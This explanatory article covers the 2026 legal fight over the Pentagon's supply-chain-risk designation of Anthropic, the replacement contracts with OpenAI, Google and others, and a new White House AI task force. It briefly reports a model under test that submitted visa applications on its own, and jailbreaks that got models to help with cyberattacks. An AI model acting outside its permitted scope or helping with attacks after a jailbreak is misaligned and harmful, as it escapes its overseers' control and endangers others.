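Lin further held that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic due process by acting before giving the company its reasons and a chance to reply. With an earlier exchange, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about access to deployed models. The Pentagon had not shown that the matter was too urgent to wait, and Hegseth himself wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

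Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts and hacking, under which a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary" that may "subvert" a system. She also found procedural failures. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones he considered, but Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical notices that discussed no alternatives. Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own regulations by using Michael's assessment in place of one from the intelligence office.

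Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared pretextual. Michael's "very close" email of March 4 reinforced that finding, because he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" two days earlier. She set aside the designation and made the injunction permanent. The government had by then conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for some agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

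Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to end a contract, which Lin allowed the Pentagon to do. The objection is stronger where Claude is built into a contractor's product, because the Pentagon cannot remove it by canceling its own agreement with Anthropic. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules appeared to cover subcontractors, and that Michael had not raised the problem in his memorandum.

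### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Lin's injunction did not affect the section 4713 designation, and on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had told the courts that it could lose billions of dollars.

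At the hearing on May 19, Judge Karen Henderson told Anthropic's lawyer that she saw no evidence of malice "despite the best efforts" of Michael. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she called the designation "a spectacular overreach". The other two judges, Trump appointees Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted that the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

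The panel split the same way on September 25, ruling against Anthropic by two votes to one. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), he took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what the company does. On this reading, a company that trains its model to observe certain limits can be a supply-chain risk even if it tells the Pentagon exactly what it is doing.

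Henderson dissented. She reasoned that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being legally deemed a national security threat.

The text gives both sides some support. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and someone can "extract data" without malice, which favors the majority. But most software suppliers control how their products work and decline to allow some uses. If that is enough to meet the definition, it excludes very few of them, and the main safeguard left is the Secretary's judgment of the danger, to which the majority held that courts owe particular deference.

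Anthropic also objected that Hegseth had claimed urgency to skip the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. The majority held that any error was harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his decision. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority concluded that Anthropic could no longer show that the lack of an earlier hearing had harmed it. The majority also held that the need to move quickly let the Pentagon give notice after the exclusion. However, Anthropic's later hearing was before an official who had already said publicly that his decision was final. Lin had rejected a similar harmless-error argument in her case, because a court cannot presume that a response before the decision would have changed nothing.

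The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety as free speech, but found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for that advocacy. It also accepted his choice of "a clean break" over an inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different orders under different laws, and neither has authority over the other. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. A company can fall outside that definition and still meet the one in section 4713.

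Lin found unconstitutional retaliation and a denial of due process, while the D.C. Circuit majority found neither, although Hegseth had made both designations on the same day and Michael's memorandum was central to both cases. Each ruling applies only to the orders that court reviewed. The section 4713 designation therefore still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling bars agencies from carrying out Trump's wider ban and the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's boycott of Anthropic's other business.

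### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They argued that the designation was pretextual because the Pentagon announced the penalty on social media before it began any formal process or wrote down its reasons. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they also warned that the ruling would apply to every defense contractor,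 because Congress gave no other court the power to review these designations. Former CIA Director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians also urged a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The pattern is suggestive but rests on few examples. The request for a rehearing does not suspend the section 4713 designation. Wilczynski and colleagues note that the government's Ninth Circuit appeal of Lin's preliminary injunction was also still open in October. The two sides had paused that appeal to wait for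 a ruling, which had been issued by then.

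## Replacing Anthropic and a wider role over AI companies, March to December 2026

### OpenAI's contract

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation on February 27, he and Sam Altman declared an agreement in principle for OpenAI's models to replace Claude, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. Altman said he had guarantees that the Pentagon would not use the models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hegseth had just refused to give Anthropic the same guarantees, so observers suspected that OpenAI's were weaker.

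OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes parts of the contract but not its price. The main clause lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law and established safety protocols. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This mostly restates existing rules, which do not require a person to approve each strike, so it leaves room for a fully autonomous weapon that has passed the department's review.

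OpenAI said one provision would hold the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules of early 2026, even if it later relaxed its own policies, because the contract refers to those rules "as they exist today". The blogger drew337494 quotes this passage in *Perfectly Transparent* and is unsure about it. Even if OpenAI is right, the contract still permits whatever those rules permit.

OpenAI put more weight on technical controls. It keeps its models on cloud servers, runs its own safety software and has its staff involved in the work. The software includes classifiers that flag forbidden uses, which OpenAI said would let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits. OpenAI therefore has a closer view of military use, and more continuing access to its model, than Anthropic had. The Pentagon accepted this even though Michael had accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational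 veto". For Michael, the important difference was that OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes".

The first version drew so much criticism that Altman announced additions on March 2. According to The Intercept (2026), he said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. The new text also rules out intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. On its face, this would stop an analyst from using OpenAI's models to track Americans through a data broker's location records, even where the law allows it. That comes close to what Anthropic had reportedly been asking for when its talks collapsed. But the clause covers only intentional surveillance and refers back to existing law, which gives Pentagon lawyers room to interpret it. The Intercept wrote that OpenAI's muddled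 messaging that week had raised more questions.

OpenAI also told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### Google, xAI and the classified networks

The Pentagon made similar agreements with OpenAI's rivals, but much less of their wording is public.

| Supplier | Date (2026) | Permitted use | Known wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
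| xAI | Late February | All lawful uses | None published |
| OpenAI | February 27, amended in March | "All lawful purposes" | Partly published |
| Google | Late April | "Any lawful government purpose" | Reported by the press, not published |
| Eight companies, including these three | May 1 | "Lawful operational use" | None published |

According to press reports, Google's contract includes the phrase "any lawful government purpose", which Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies* repeated from Reuters. The contract reportedly says that the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also says that Google has no right to veto lawful military decisions, so Google can cite these limits as a shared understanding but has little power to enforce them.

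On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI) and the start-up Reflection, and added Oracle hours later (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's categories for classified networks, and were announced without dollar values. Not all eight companies replace Claude directly, since Oracle and Amazon mainly supply cloud computing and Nvidia mainly supplies chips. Reflection makes what DW describes as powerful open models. Customers can run these on their own machines, so Reflection has little practical means of restricting how they use them.

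Senator Warren's office complained in its July 2026 *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". Publishing a clause on surveillance of Americans need not reveal any operation, though some secrecy about classified work is unavoidable. OpenAI published its clause without any evident harm to the military. Until the other companies do the same, outsiders cannot tell whether their contracts have limits like OpenAI's or none.

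### How much work had moved by September

Michael told reporters on September 10 that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and was "on track" to finish by the end of the month. He said it had moved the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven combines intelligence and helps commanders direct forces, so it was probably the most important system to move.

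These figures are Michael's own. He introduced the 90 percent with "I'd say" and did not specify whether he was counting users, software systems or the volume of requests. The remaining 10 percent could be a few minor programs or the hardest ones to rebuild. The work was also running late by one measure, since the 180 days allowed in the March removal order had ended around September 1. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon met the new target of October 1.

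Michael said the change had "been great". He said military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He gave no test results and did not say which version of Claude they had used. If it was an old version, the comparison with a new ChatGPT would show the benefit of updating the software, regardless of which company made it.

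His argument for having several suppliers is stronger. He said that, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by depending on one model, because the leading company can change from month to month. But the Pentagon gained a choice of models by adding suppliers, which it could have done while keeping Anthropic.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal is separate from the classified migration because it handles unclassified work and the dispute kept Claude off it. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Both are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data.

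Michael said in June that monthly AI users had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months. Higher figures followed in July, in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026), and in September, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). These figures come from Pentagon officials. They count people who opened the tools and don't measure how much the tools helped. Most of the growth came before ChatGPT and Grok were available.

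Two officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent at a conference in September gave different impressions of GenAI.mil. One used it for everything possible and refused to look at staff work that had not gone through AI at least once. The other paid for Claude at home, could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, and complained of being unable to build agents or connect GenAI.mil to an email inbox. The Pentagon was training some sailors to build agents in July, so access may vary. The second official's complaint was mostly about the restrictions around the models, which changing suppliers would not fix.

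### The refusal to readmit Anthropic

By September, other parts of the administration had reconciled with Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios on the sidelines of a G20 summit that "We trust Anthropic," and that the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side." Michael contradicted him on X the next day, September 3, writing that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defense industry. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took the exchange as a sign that the administration was not fully aligned.

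Michael was right on the legal point, because the section 4713 designation remained in force. Lutnick was speaking about trust, not the designation, and his department had a different dispute with Anthropic that summer. Michael later said he was glad the company had "fixed their issues with the rest of the government", but that the Pentagon still needed software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026). In October he said Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion.

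Michael's explanation in September was about contract terms, and he did not repeat the sabotage warnings that government lawyers had made in court. If the terms are the real obstacle, Anthropic could presumably resolve the dispute by accepting them. But a company that the Pentagon suspects of planting hidden flaws should stay out even if it signs.

The exclusion may also have had an exception. In April, Axios cited unnamed sources who said the NSA, a Pentagon agency, was using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Such use would mean that the Pentagon judged at least one Anthropic model too useful to give up. It would not refute Michael's case for the designation, because an agency can study a hacking tool without relying on it in battle.

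### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Michael's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. The name change gave it no new technology or powers.

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a separate White House body, and named its four leaders. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the chair, and Michael is a vice chair. The other two leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The force has no budget or statutory authority and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

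Michael is responsible for relations with the AI companies and for building the system through which they report incidents, which is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The first case involved a model that Anthropic was testing, which had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force responded by telling companies to report any such "rogue behavior" and correct it at once (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

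The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists the three areas of risk that the report will cover:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses
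- control of AI models and accountability for them

The members did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. Their work builds on an accord that Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic, signed in September. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and carries no penalties.

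Michael's several jobs make this reporting system harder to run well. Companies report problems more readily when they expect help rather than punishment, but Michael also oversees the Pentagon's AI contracts and has threatened sanctions against companies that do not cooperate. He also wrote the memorandum that Anthropic is fighting in court. However, his office has technical staff and regular dealings with all the main companies, which few other parts of the government have.

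Michael's AI office became less open that autumn. Its website now names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and Stanley's deputy. In November, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven program, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI start-up, told Vincent that reorganizing is normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." A former military official warned that secrecy raised the risk of misuse because the military had built AI so deeply into its networks.

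### Export controls as a sanction

In an interview with The Information the day after the task force adopted its charter, Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of technology, and said the executive branch had other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

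Export controls restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners. A company that offers one model online worldwide may be unable to quickly separate users by nationality, so an order about foreigners can force it to withdraw the model for everyone. This had already happened to Anthropic when the Commerce Department used export controls against two of its most capable models on June 12. Both went offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

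Michael presented that episode as proof that the government would act. By his account, officials discovered that someone had jailbroken a model, Anthropic refused to pull it back, and within two hours the company was under export controls. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also traces the shutdown of one model, Claude Fable 5, to a jailbreak, but calls the jailbreak "alleged" and "narrow". Lutnick's remark that Anthropic had "done what we asked" is consistent with the Commerce Department making demands that the company eventually met. Michael's account is the only evidence that Anthropic first refused and that the department acted within two hours.

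How broad the jailbreak was matters because no frontier AI company has eliminated jailbreaks. AI Frontiers mentions one that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and research that found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks in two of four leading models. If a narrow jailbreak is enough to take a model offline, officials could do this to almost any company, and the main decision would be which one to target. Rasser argued for a response between doing nothing and shutting a model down.

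Michael argues that the government may need to act within hours, too quickly to wait for a new law. Export controls already exist and evidently work. But Congress wrote them to keep technology from foreign adversaries, not to make American companies cooperate, and "cooperation" can mean anything from fixing a dangerous flaw to accepting a contract term. In February Michael had objected that it was "not democratic" for a company to add its own rules to those of Congress. His readiness to use export laws this way invites a similar objection, because doing so lets officials impose requirements that Congress never set.

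### Michael's views on AI risk

Michael takes some dangers from AI seriously, especially in cybersecurity. At a *Washington Post* event on June 4, he said he was worried about models that amount to "cyber weapons", such as Mythos, and that their makers had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful". He favored letting the government examine such models for 30 days to find weaknesses in places like electricity grids and hospitals, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). He gave the companies, "even Anthropic", credit for agreeing. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic came eight days after the event.

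Michael is much more skeptical of warnings about human extinction. In September Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had left Anthropic, wrote in a post that people inside the industry believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 150 million views. Michael told a defense conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop", and described the post as "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". He said the free market, industry cooperation and work with the government could reduce the harms.

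Coxon's argument was about competition, so the free market is a weak answer to it. If companies take risks because they fear losing to a rival, more competition could make the problem worse. Cooperation and government involvement are better answers, and Michael's task force could in principle provide both. According to Graham, the Pentagon's top AI officer raised another objection that month, calling "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach to demands for a slowdown. That objection applies to a slowdown by the United States alone, and is weaker against one that other countries join.

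In the October interview, Michael said, "You can't give models the control over humans." He also questioned companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that their rivals cannot do it first. Yet such a request is a reasonable response to the race Coxon described, because a company that holds back alone may lose its place to one that does not.
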